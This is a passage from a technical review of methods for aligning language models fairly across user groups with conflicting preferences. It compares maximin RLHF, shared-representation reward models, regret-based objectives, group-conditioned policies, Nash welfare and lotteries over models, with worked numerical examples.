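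| P1 to P3 (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Opposed instructions, with 30–63% of pairs contested in P1 | Majority loses at most one point against ordinary RLHF | Minority gains 4–16 points on skewed data |
| Maths answers (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Opposed on 80% of the score, agreed on 20% | Missing from the main results | 0.415 even with true preferences |

The results roughly match the two-group model's prediction, with no visible cost in the top rows and signs of a cost further down. The support is weak because the rows differ in language model, task, scoring and baseline as well as in the amount of conflict, and because P1 to P3 would not fit the pattern if their baseline were the right one.

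None of these studies varied only the degree of conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio between the groups, and Mukherjee and colleagues varied the minority's share of the data, but neither changed the groups' preferences. The closest comparison is between forecasts and rankings, which used the same questions, groups and language models but left different amounts of room for compromise. But ranking was also harder to learn. Fine-tuning on the most popular answers, before any reinforcement learning, lowered Gemma-2-2B's average ranking score from 0.461 to 0.339.

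The data for a proper test already exist. Poddar and colleagues' two invented users disagree on about 6% of UltraFeedback's pairs. A researcher could mix those pairs with ones on which the users agree, raising the contested share in steps from 6% to 100%. At each step, the researcher would have one user represent 80% of the population, then train one model for the average and another for the worse-off user. If there were no compromise answers, the price of fairness should rise from about 2% to 37.5%. If it rose much less, the models would have found answers that both users liked.

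## Costs that do not come from conflict

Worst-group training can make users less satisfied even when every group wants the same answers. This can happen when a small group has supplied too little feedback, when a group's members choose inconsistently, or when the developer compares the groups' satisfaction on mismatched scales. An experiment measures the loss of satisfaction from these problems together with any loss from real conflict, so its result can overstate the loss that fairness itself requires.

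### When a small group supplies little data

If a minority provides 1% of a developer's 10,000 comparisons, the developer has to fit the minority's reward model to 100 choices. A reward model built on GPT-2 weighs hundreds of features of a response, so many different weightings fit 100 choices equally well but can score responses that nobody has compared differently. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it moves the language model towards any response that the reward model overrates.

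Errors in the minority's reward model do little harm under average-satisfaction alignment, because the minority's scores make up 1% of the objective. Maximin can put all the weight on those scores, so training may follow a faulty reward model and lower the majority's satisfaction without raising the minority's.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the original film review test with smaller and smaller minorities. As the minority's share of the data fell, its score under MaxMin-RLHF dropped further below that of a model trained on the true preferences. The minority needed about 20% of the data to reach rough parity with the majority.

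Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, which Mukherjee and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, lets the minority's reward model draw on everyone's data:

1. Take the long list of numbers by which a language model represents a prompt and response.
2. Add a layer that condenses this list into a few traits, and use the same layer for every group.
3. Give each group its own weights on the traits, so that a response's score for a group is a weighted sum.
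4. Fit the layer and all the weights together, using every group's comparisons.
5. Subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the scores, then train the language model for whichever group has the lowest score.

If both groups like short reviews, the majority's choices help to define brevity, and the minority's few choices are needed only to determine how much the minority cares about it.

Mukherjee and colleagues state a guarantee that every group's estimation error shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, instead of the number from that group. For a 1% minority, that would make the error bound roughly ten times smaller. The guarantee is too strong as stated, because it would cover a group that had supplied a single comparison, which isn't enough to determine that group's weights. The proof treats each group's error as if everyone's comparisons constrained it, when only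 the group's own do. Sharing still helps, because the minority's data have to determine only a handful of weights instead of hundreds.

On their own version of the film review task, where a short, positive review can suit both groups, the average scores were:

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF: minority / majority | SharedRep-RLHF: minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.445 | 0.687 / 0.693 |
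| 10% | 0.647 / 0.592 | 0.706 / 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.523 | 0.725 / 0.750 |
| True preferences known | 0.808 / 0.848 | 0.808 / 0.848 |

All of these models are designed to maximise the lowest score, so the differences between them can't come from that objective. With a 1% minority, average satisfaction is 0.45 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.85 under the model that knows the true preferences. Errors in learning the preferences therefore lower the average by 47%, and they hurt both groups. Scarce data can't fully explain this loss, since the average is still 34% below that of the model with the true preferences when the minority supplies a fifth of the data.

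SharedRep-RLHF didn't always do better than MaxMin-RLHF. On the maths problems, it raised the minority's score from 0.137 to 0.288 when the minority was 5%. But MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority the higher score when it was 15% (0.317 against 0.277) or 20% (0.296 against 0.270). The two groups shared only a concern for correct answers, so the minority could learn less from the majority's data, and at these larger sizes it may have had enough data of its own. In a third task, the majority wanted mostly harmless replies and the minority wanted helpful ones. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, even though the majority was already the worse-off group by these scores.

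A developer can also collect more feedback where it is most needed. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with AI-generated guesses about what each person prefers. They use other models to estimate where the guesses are worst and collect a limited number of human labels there, giving priority to people the data represent poorly and to a group chosen in advance. Labelling 20% of comparisons this way closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on AI guesses alone and training on true labels. The people in this test were simulated, so real users might be harder to predict.

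### When a group chooses inconsistently

Suppose the members of one group pick response A over response B 60% of the time, and the members of another pick it 90% of the time. Most people in both groups prefer A, so there is no conflict. A model that predicts a probability $q$ of choosing A has an average log loss of

$$-\,a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

for a group in which the true share choosing A is $a$. The loss is lowest when $q = a$, but it doesn't fall to zero, because nobody can predict every choice of a group that is divided. This irreducible loss is 0.67 for the 60% group and 0.33 for the 90% group. Guessing 50% every time gives 0.69, so even a perfect model of the 60% group looks almost useless.

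Worst-group training on the raw loss therefore keeps favouring the inconsistent group, although that group's loss cannot fall any further. In the method of Ramesh and colleagues, the group's weight keeps growing relative to the other's. If the step size $\eta$ is 0.01 and both groups are at their lowest possible loss, the ratio grows about 32-fold every 1,000 steps. The consistent group's loss can double, from 0.33 to 0.67, before it affects the objective.

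The remedy is to subtract each group's irreducible loss and minimise the largest remainder. This remainder is the group's regret, meaning its shortfall from its own best achievable result. For two groups of equal size, the three objectives give:

| What training minimises | Predicted chance of choosing A | Loss, 60% group | Loss, 90% group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group's loss | 60% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
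| Average loss | 75% | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Worst group's regret | 76% | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

If A and B were equally likely before training and $\beta = 1$, a model trained with DPO gives A as often as people are predicted to choose it in the table. Minimising the worst loss then cuts A from 75% of answers to 60%, which leaves both groups less satisfied. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives A at least 98% of the time under all three objectives, so the harm in this example almost disappears. It could still be serious if the model has limited capacity and fits the consistent group's other prompts poorly.

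Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a case where minimizing the worst group's loss and minimizing the worst group's regret pick different models. One group's value is always 0.1, while the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The developer must estimate both means with one number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. The worst loss is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6, so worst-loss training chooses 0.6. But 0.25 of the second group's loss is noise that neither estimate can remove. Regret, which measures each group's loss relative to the better of the two estimates for that group, favors 0.3, with a worst regret of 0.03 against 0.21. If the groups are the same size, choosing 0.6 also makes the average loss 55% higher.

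Worst-regret training can also choose a poor model. In another of their examples, one model gives two groups losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second model is far better for the second group and barely worse for the first. But a third model can give the first group a loss of zero, so that group's regret is the largest under both models. Worst-regret training therefore chooses the first model, which makes that regret slightly smaller.

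A developer also cannot fix unequal noise by requiring equal error rates. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) separates the gap between two groups' errors into differences in bias, variance (which small samples increase) and noise. It proves that if the noise differs, a model can equalise the errors only by using extra information or by adding bias or variance.

Loss-based reweighting changes training only when groups have different losses, so Ramesh and colleagues' method has little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. If two directly opposed groups are the same size and equally consistent, a model trained on both has the same loss on each, so their weights stay equal and training is the same as usual. If loss-based reweighting improves results, that is therefore better evidence of scarce data or unequal difficulty than of conflict.

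### When the groups' scores aren't comparable

MaxMin-RLHF compares learned rewards, which have no common zero. Their scale isn't comparable either, because it depends on how consistently each group chooses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a group that picks its favourite 90% of the time has a gap of 2.20 points between the two responses, while a group that picks its favourite 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41. Suppose the consistent group has 80% of users, the inconsistent group always leans the other way, and both care equally about getting their favourite. The two-group model says that maximin should alternate evenly and that the price of fairness is 37.5%. What a developer would actually get depends on the yardstick:

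| What the developer maximises for the worse-off group | Majority gets its favourite | Fall in average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with each group's least favourite at zero | 16% of the time | 63% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each group | 50% | 37.5% |
| Win rate against a model that alternates evenly | 50% | 37.5% |
| Raw score minus the group's best score (regret) | 84% | 12% |
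| Win rate against a model that always sides with the majority | 100% | 0 |

Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 changes which group appears worse off. If the majority gets its favourite 30% of the time, the raw scores are 0.66 for the majority and 0.28 for the minority, so the minority seems worse off. After rescaling, the majority scores 0.3 and the minority 0.7, so the majority seems worse off.

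Regret favours the majority here because the minority's scores span such a small range that it never seems to lose much. That would be right if the minority's members chose inconsistently because they barely cared, but choices alone don't show whether they did. Win rate avoids this problem with scale but depends on the opponent. Against a model that already gives the majority its favourite every time, the majority can't win more than half of comparisons, so any concession to the minority leaves the majority with the lowest win rate.

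A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so it can fall while the average score rises. In the film review test with a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the majority's average score from 0.445 to 0.693, but its win rate against the model with access to the true preferences fell from 26.7% to 21.3%.

Researchers have several ways of putting rewards on a common scale. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, correct each group's score as follows:

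$$\tilde r_g(x,y) = r_g(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_g(x,y')/\beta}\right]$$

Adding ten points to all of a group's scores now changes nothing, because the second term also rises by ten. The correction also turns maximin into a form of worst-regret training. If $\pi_g$ is the best model for group $g$ alone, the formula for $\pi_g$ implies that the group's corrected reward minus the usual KL penalty equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_g)$. This is zero when the group gets its best model and negative otherwise, so maximin minimises the largest KL divergence from any group's best model. The correction doesn't remove the effect of inconsistency, because an inconsistent group's scores are close together and its best model stays near the starting point.

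Another approach is to subtract a group's average past reward and divide by the spread of those rewards. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) do this in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* so that groups with typically low rewards still get a useful training signal. This wouldn't help a developer find the worst-off group, because every group's average over its own history becomes zero.

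### Training a model for each group alone

A developer can separate the effects of conflict from those of other causes by training a separate model on each group's feedback alone and comparing each one with the shared maximin model. The starting model, the amount of training and the test prompts should be the same for all the models.

| Main cause of a group's poor result | Result with the group's own model | Effect of more data from the group |
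|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Much better than with the shared model | The gap remains |
| Scarce data | Also poor | Both models improve |
| Noise or a harsh yardstick | Also poor | Little change |

A gap between the two models isn't proof of conflict, because the shared model may simply have trained badly. Wang, Gui and colleagues' results include such a case. They trained Qwen 2.5-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, which can stand in for three groups with different priorities. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of the untuned model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the win rates were:

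| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for that aim alone | 56.1% | 54.3% | 62.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |

Conflict between the aims can explain little of the 10 points by which MaxMin-RLHF falls short of the separate model on helpfulness. Wang, Gui and colleagues' own method, MPO, falls only 1.2 points short, while scoring higher than MaxMin-RLHF on humor and only 0.7 points lower on harmlessness. MPO combines the three separate models by multiplying their probabilities for each response, with a weight on each model, and needs no further reinforcement learning. MaxMin-RLHF used different reward models, and those or its training may explain its larger shortfall.

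The choice of measure still matters after this check. In the same figures, MPO's lowest win rate is for harmlessness, but its largest shortfall from a separate model is for humour, at 5.1 points. A developer maximising the lowest win rate would therefore work on harmlessness next, while one minimising the worst regret would work on humour.

The check is least reliable for small groups. A model trained on 100 comparisons may be so poor that the shared model matches it, and the group then seems to have no regret. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, where they group hospital patients by which medical tests the patients have had. They estimate each group's lowest achievable loss by training models on part of the group's data and testing them on the rest. They lower the estimate by a margin for sampling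 error, which is larger for small groups, so that they are less likely to overlook a group that could still improve. The margin doesn't fully account for what a small group's model could have learnt from other groups' data, so a developer should also repeat the check with different amounts of data.

The maths experiment is a good candidate for this check, because its maximin model with the true preferences scored 0.784 for the majority but only 0.415 for the minority. A maximin model should keep lowering the majority's score as long as that raises the minority's. Either training stopped too early, or 0.415 is close to the highest score any model could get on the minority's scale. If a model trained only for the minority also scored about 0.4, the minority's low score would give almost no information about conflict.

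## Ways to lower the cost when groups are opposed

When groups of users want opposite answers, a developer can lower the cost of maximin alignment by giving the model more options, such as answering each group differently. The developer can also relax the maximin objective, but then the worst-off group gets less.

### Answering each group differently

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* gives the simplest case. Two groups of users are equally common and prefer opposite responses, each valuing its favourite at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy then has an average value of 1/2. A group-conditioned policy, which chooses a response based on the user's group, gives everyone their favourite and averages 1. It still averages 1 when the groups are split 80/20, whereas a single policy averages at most 0.8, or 0.5 under maximin.

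A developer can easily train a separate policy for each group if every user belongs to exactly one. But real groups overlap. A woman over 45 belongs to at least two, and the assistant can give her only one answer. Treating every combination of memberships as its own group would remove the overlap, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data.

The October 2026 paper proposes Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) for this problem. GLHF works on one prompt with a fixed set of candidate responses. The developer lists the groups in advance, then collects one comparison from each user and that user's group memberships. The developer doesn't need to know the groups' sizes or how strongly anyone feels.

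For each group, GLHF keeps a weight and a set of probabilities for the candidate responses. When a user arrives, it mixes the probabilities of all the user's groups according to the groups' weights. After the user compares two responses, it updates each of those groups. The final policy is an average of the policies from all training rounds.

With enough data, GLHF guarantees for all listed groups at once that no fixed mix of responses beats its answers in comparisons judged by a group's members. The error for each group depends mainly on how many comparisons came from that group, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, each group's distortion (the worst-case ratio of the best achievable satisfaction to the actual satisfaction) is at most the minimum that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. At $\beta = 5$, this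 bound guarantees each group only 39% of the satisfaction that its own best fixed mix would give it.

A second bound is much better for groups whose members agree. Let $R$ be the gap between what members would get if each received their personal favourite and what they get from the group's best fixed mix. Leaving out sampling error, a group's shortfall from that best mix is at most

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1} - 1\right) R.$$

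If all the members share a favourite that the model can give every time, $R$ and the shortfall are both zero. If personal favourites would give 0.92 on average and the best fixed mix gives 0.90, the shortfall at $\beta = 5$ is at most 0.03, so the group gets at least 0.87, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.36.

The choice of groups matters a great deal. The paper proves that no method can improve on the general bound when group membership is unrelated to preferences. Age and gender barely helped Orlikowski and colleagues' model predict how a new person would rate a text, so a developer who conditions on demographics alone may gain little.

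### The coffee test

The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people who had each rated four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into a single simulated comparison for training, then used the ratings of people left out of training to measure satisfaction. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents and people who work from home.

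| Method | Average distortion of the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally often, with no training | 1.12 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

A distortion of 1.08 means the worst-served group got about 93% of what its best fixed mix would have given it, compared with 78% at 1.28. Average satisfaction across all users was also about 1% higher with GLHF than with Nash learning.

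The result is less impressive next to the table's second row, where serving the coffees at random did nearly as well for the worst-served group as GLHF did. Most of GLHF's improvement over Nash learning therefore came from avoiding the harm of training on everyone's pooled choices. The researchers had also picked three of the groups because their preferences ran against the population's. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people rating six explanations of why the sky is blue. GLHF scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random answers 1.74. Random answers did badly partly because two of the six explanations were wrong.

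Neither test checks the guarantee. With the coffee study's numbers, the published bound on GLHF's error for the over-45s is larger than 1, the largest error possible. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take roughly 190,000 comparisons from that group alone.

### When the model can't answer groups differently

The assistant has to know which group a user belongs to, and people may not want to tell a chatbot their religion or politics. It could guess instead. Suppose two groups are directly opposed, 80% of users are in the majority, and the guess is right 70% of the time for both groups. Giving each user the answer that suits their guessed group yields an average satisfaction of 0.7 in both groups, compared with 0.5 under maximin without the guess. This cuts the price of fairness from 37.5% to 12.5%. Training for average satisfaction would still produce a model that always sides with the majority,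 because that gives an overall average of 0.8. If the guess were right more than 80% of the time, both kinds of training would produce a model that uses the guess, and the price of fairness would be zero.

Group-conditioning doesn't reduce the cost when people have preferences about what the assistant does for others. Someone who thinks the assistant should never write a leaflet against immigration won't be satisfied if it refuses them but writes the leaflet for their neighbour. Group-conditioning also doesn't help with decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as which posts to remove from a shared site or which requests are too dangerous to answer. Questions of fact should get the same answer for every group.

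### Mixing the average with the minimum

If one policy has to serve everyone, the developer can aim for something between the two objectives. Ramesh and colleagues, who developed GR-DPO, suggest minimising a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst group's loss:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) \;+\; \chi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss for group $g$, and $\mu_g$ is that group's weight in the average. Setting $\chi$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives worst-group training. It looks as if a developer could adjust $\chi$ gradually.

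In the two-group model it behaves more like a switch. The matching objective for satisfaction is

$$(1-\chi)\left[\,p\,U_{\text{maj}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{min}}\,\right] + \chi \min\{U_{\text{maj}},\, U_{\text{min}}\}.$$

As long as the minority is worse off, the minimum is the minority's satisfaction. The majority's satisfaction then has a total weight of $(1-\chi)p$, and the minority's has the rest. Because one group gains exactly what the other loses, the best model sides entirely with whichever group has more weight. The majority has more until

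$$(1-\chi)\,p = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \chi = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.375. Below it, the model sides with the majority on every contested prompt, as it would if $\chi$ were zero. Above it, the model splits its answers evenly between the groups, because favoring the minority any further would make the majority the worse-off group. Raising $\chi$ from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore take the model from no protection for the minority to full maximin. The threshold is the same however few prompts are contested.

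The KL penalty smooths this out. Suppose the groups are directly opposed and the starting model gives both favourites equally often. The majority's weight exceeds the minority's by $s = 2(1-\chi)p - 1$, which is $0.6 - 1.6\chi$ at an 80/20 split. While $s$ is positive, the best model gives the majority's favourite with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s/\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty for moving away from an even split gets steeper the further the model goes, so a small advantage in weight now moves the model only part of the way.

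| $\chi$ | Majority's favourite, no penalty | With $\beta = 0.05$ | With $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 99.6% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 92% | 62% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 69% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the penalty is weak, most of the change happens within a narrow range of $\chi$. The starting model also affects how high $\chi$ must be to reach an even split. If that model already gave the majority's favourite 90% of the time, then with $\beta = 0.25$ the developer would have to raise $\chi$ to about 0.72.

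Differences in strength of preference also make the change more gradual. At an 80/20 split, the minority needs a preference 4 times as strong as the majority's to win a contested prompt when $\chi$ is 0, but only 1.8 times as strong when $\chi$ is 0.2. As $\chi$ rises, the prompts therefore switch a few at a time, starting with those that matter most to the minority.

### Setting a floor

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a more direct approach, in which the developer maximises the population's satisfaction while keeping a protected group's satisfaction at or above a chosen minimum. They estimate separate rewards for the population and the protected group from comparisons, and prove limits on how far errors in those estimates can cause the trained model to fall short of the minimum.

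When two directly opposed groups are split 80/20, a floor of $f$ on the minority's satisfaction makes average satisfaction $0.8 - 0.6f$. Raising the floor lowers that average steadily, by 0.06 for each 0.1 added. But the floor is an absolute level, which pairwise choices don't reveal, so the developer has to decide what a satisfaction of 0.3 means before promising it.

### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies people's satisfaction together instead of adding it up. A product falls to zero if anyone gets nothing, so a model that maximises it can't ignore a minority altogether. If every user counts once, the product for two groups is equivalent to

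$$U_{\text{maj}}^{\,p} \; U_{\text{min}}^{\,1-p}.$$

When the groups are directly opposed, $U_{\text{maj}} = q$ and $U_{\text{min}} = 1-q$, and the product is highest at $q = p$, so each group gets its way in proportion to its size. At 80/20, the majority gets 0.8 and the minority 0.2, so average satisfaction is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. That is 15% below the best possible average, compared with 37.5% for maximin.

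Zhong and colleagues place Nash welfare in a family of objectives with a parameter $\alpha$. Averaging is $\alpha = 1$, Nash welfare is $\alpha = 0$, and the objective approaches maximin as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity. Unlike $\chi$, this parameter moves the two-group model gradually even without a KL penalty:

| Objective | Majority | Minority | Average user | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
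| Average satisfaction | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 15% |
| $\alpha = -1$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Maximin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37.5% |

Switching from maximin to Nash welfare raises the average but makes the minority worse off. Each member of the minority loses 0.3 and each member of the majority gains 0.3, so the average rises only because the majority has four times as many people. With a 95/5 split, the average under Nash welfare is only 4.7% below the maximum, but each member of the minority gets 0.05, which is close to nothing.

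Whether that is fair depends on whether a group's size should matter. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) compares maximin and Nash welfare for voters who each like some options and dislike the rest. Under maximin, a voter could stay at home without changing the result if another voter had the same tastes. Under Nash welfare, if 10% of voters share the same tastes, they will like the outcome at least 10% of the time. Aziz and colleagues think that maximin makes sense for a club that has to give its members important training, but that group size should count when a broadcaster divides its airtime. By that reasoning, a developer might use maximin for help with medical or legal problems and Nash welfare for matters of taste.

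(The saving also depends on counting users and not groups. If each group contributes one factor to the product whatever its size, the product is $q(1-q)$, and Nash welfare gives the same even split as maximin.)

### Where Nash welfare puts zero

Adding the same amount to everybody's satisfaction doesn't change which model has the highest average or the highest minimum, but it can change which has the highest product. This affects the Nash model, which maximizes the product, whenever the groups agree on some prompts, because those prompts raise both groups' satisfaction well above zero. With an 80/20 split, the Nash model follows the majority's preference on every contested prompt unless more than 75% of prompts are contested. If 10% are contested, it is identical to the average-satisfaction model, so it loses no average satisfaction but gives the minority no added protection.

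A developer can restore the 80/20 division of contested prompts by counting only each group's gain in satisfaction over what it would get if the other group won every contested prompt. With 10% of prompts contested, average satisfaction is then 1.2% below its maximum, compared with 3.1% under maximin, and the minority's satisfaction is 0.92 instead of 0.95.

Zhong and colleagues instead set zero at each party's least favourite response to the prompt. They also multiply the parties' rewards within each prompt before averaging over prompts, so any response that is one party's least favourite scores zero, however much the others like it. A compromise worth 0.1 to each of two parties scores 0.01, which beats a response worth 1 to one party and 0 to the other. Applied prompt by prompt, Nash welfare can leave the average user worse off than maximin does, because maximin can alternate between the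 two parties' favourites.

### Proportional answers without group labels

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that pooled comparisons contain some information about the groups' sizes even when the developer does not know which group each rater belongs to. If there are two responses and everyone chooses consistently, an 80/20 split in the choices means an 80/20 split in the population. Their method finds the population shares compatible with the data and trains a model to give each group's favourite response roughly in proportion to the group's size. For two opposed groups, the result is the same as with Nash welfare. The method also has a setting that gradually moves the model towards the response that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one.

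With three or more responses, different populations can produce identical comparisons, so exact proportionality is impossible. The guarantee also covers only each group's first choice. If everyone values a compromise at 0.9 but nobody ranks it first, its population share is zero. A model that ignored it and split its answers 80/20 between the groups' first choices would average 0.68 instead of 0.9. Inconsistent raters can also make a population look divided when it isn't. If everyone prefers response A to response B but picks A only 80% of the time, a model that matches the data will give B a fifth of the time, which benefits nobody.

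### Drawing from several models

Instead of training a new model, a company could send each request to one of several existing models, chosen at random. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out how to set the probabilities in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no rival model or mix of models can beat in pooled comparisons. A robust lottery gives the best guarantee when the population might differ from the one in the data. Its parameter $\rho$ is the fraction of the population's weight that could shift from some groups to others. At $\rho = 0$ it is the ordinary maximal lottery, and at $\rho = 1$ it protects the worst-served group.

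Suppose one model always gives the majority's favourite and another always gives the minority's, with an 80/20 split. Until $\rho$ reaches 0.3, the robust lottery uses only the majority's model, because the majority would still be at least half the population after any shift. Beyond that, it uses the majority's model with probability $1/(0.4 + 2\rho)$, which falls to one half at $\rho = 0.8$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.71 for the majority's model and 0.29 for the minority's, and the price is 21%. The lottery can't do better than a single model that varies its answers in the same proportions, but it avoids the need to train one.

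Khalaf and colleagues tested this on votes from LMArena, a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They grouped the votes by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly every time, while the robust one spread its choices over several models. As $\rho$ rose, win rates on votes the researchers had held back improved for the worst-served groups and fell modestly for the best-served groups. A second dataset, grouped by ethnicity, gave a similar result.

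The five most disputed pairs of models had reported reversal rates of 42–47%. These figures match the chance that two randomly drawn votes come from languages whose majorities favour different models, which can never exceed 50%. They don't mean that people disagreed on nearly half of their comparisons. A pair can score 47% even if every language's majority is narrow.

Some of the majorities also rest on very few votes. The most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, had 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. If two models were equally good in every language, the English majority would differ from the other three about one time in eight by chance. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a few such splits would be unsurprising even if speakers of all four languages had the same preferences.

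If different models do best in different languages, a company can detect the language of each prompt and send it to the best model for that language, rather than choosing a model at random. A lottery is more useful for groups that the company can't identify from the prompt.
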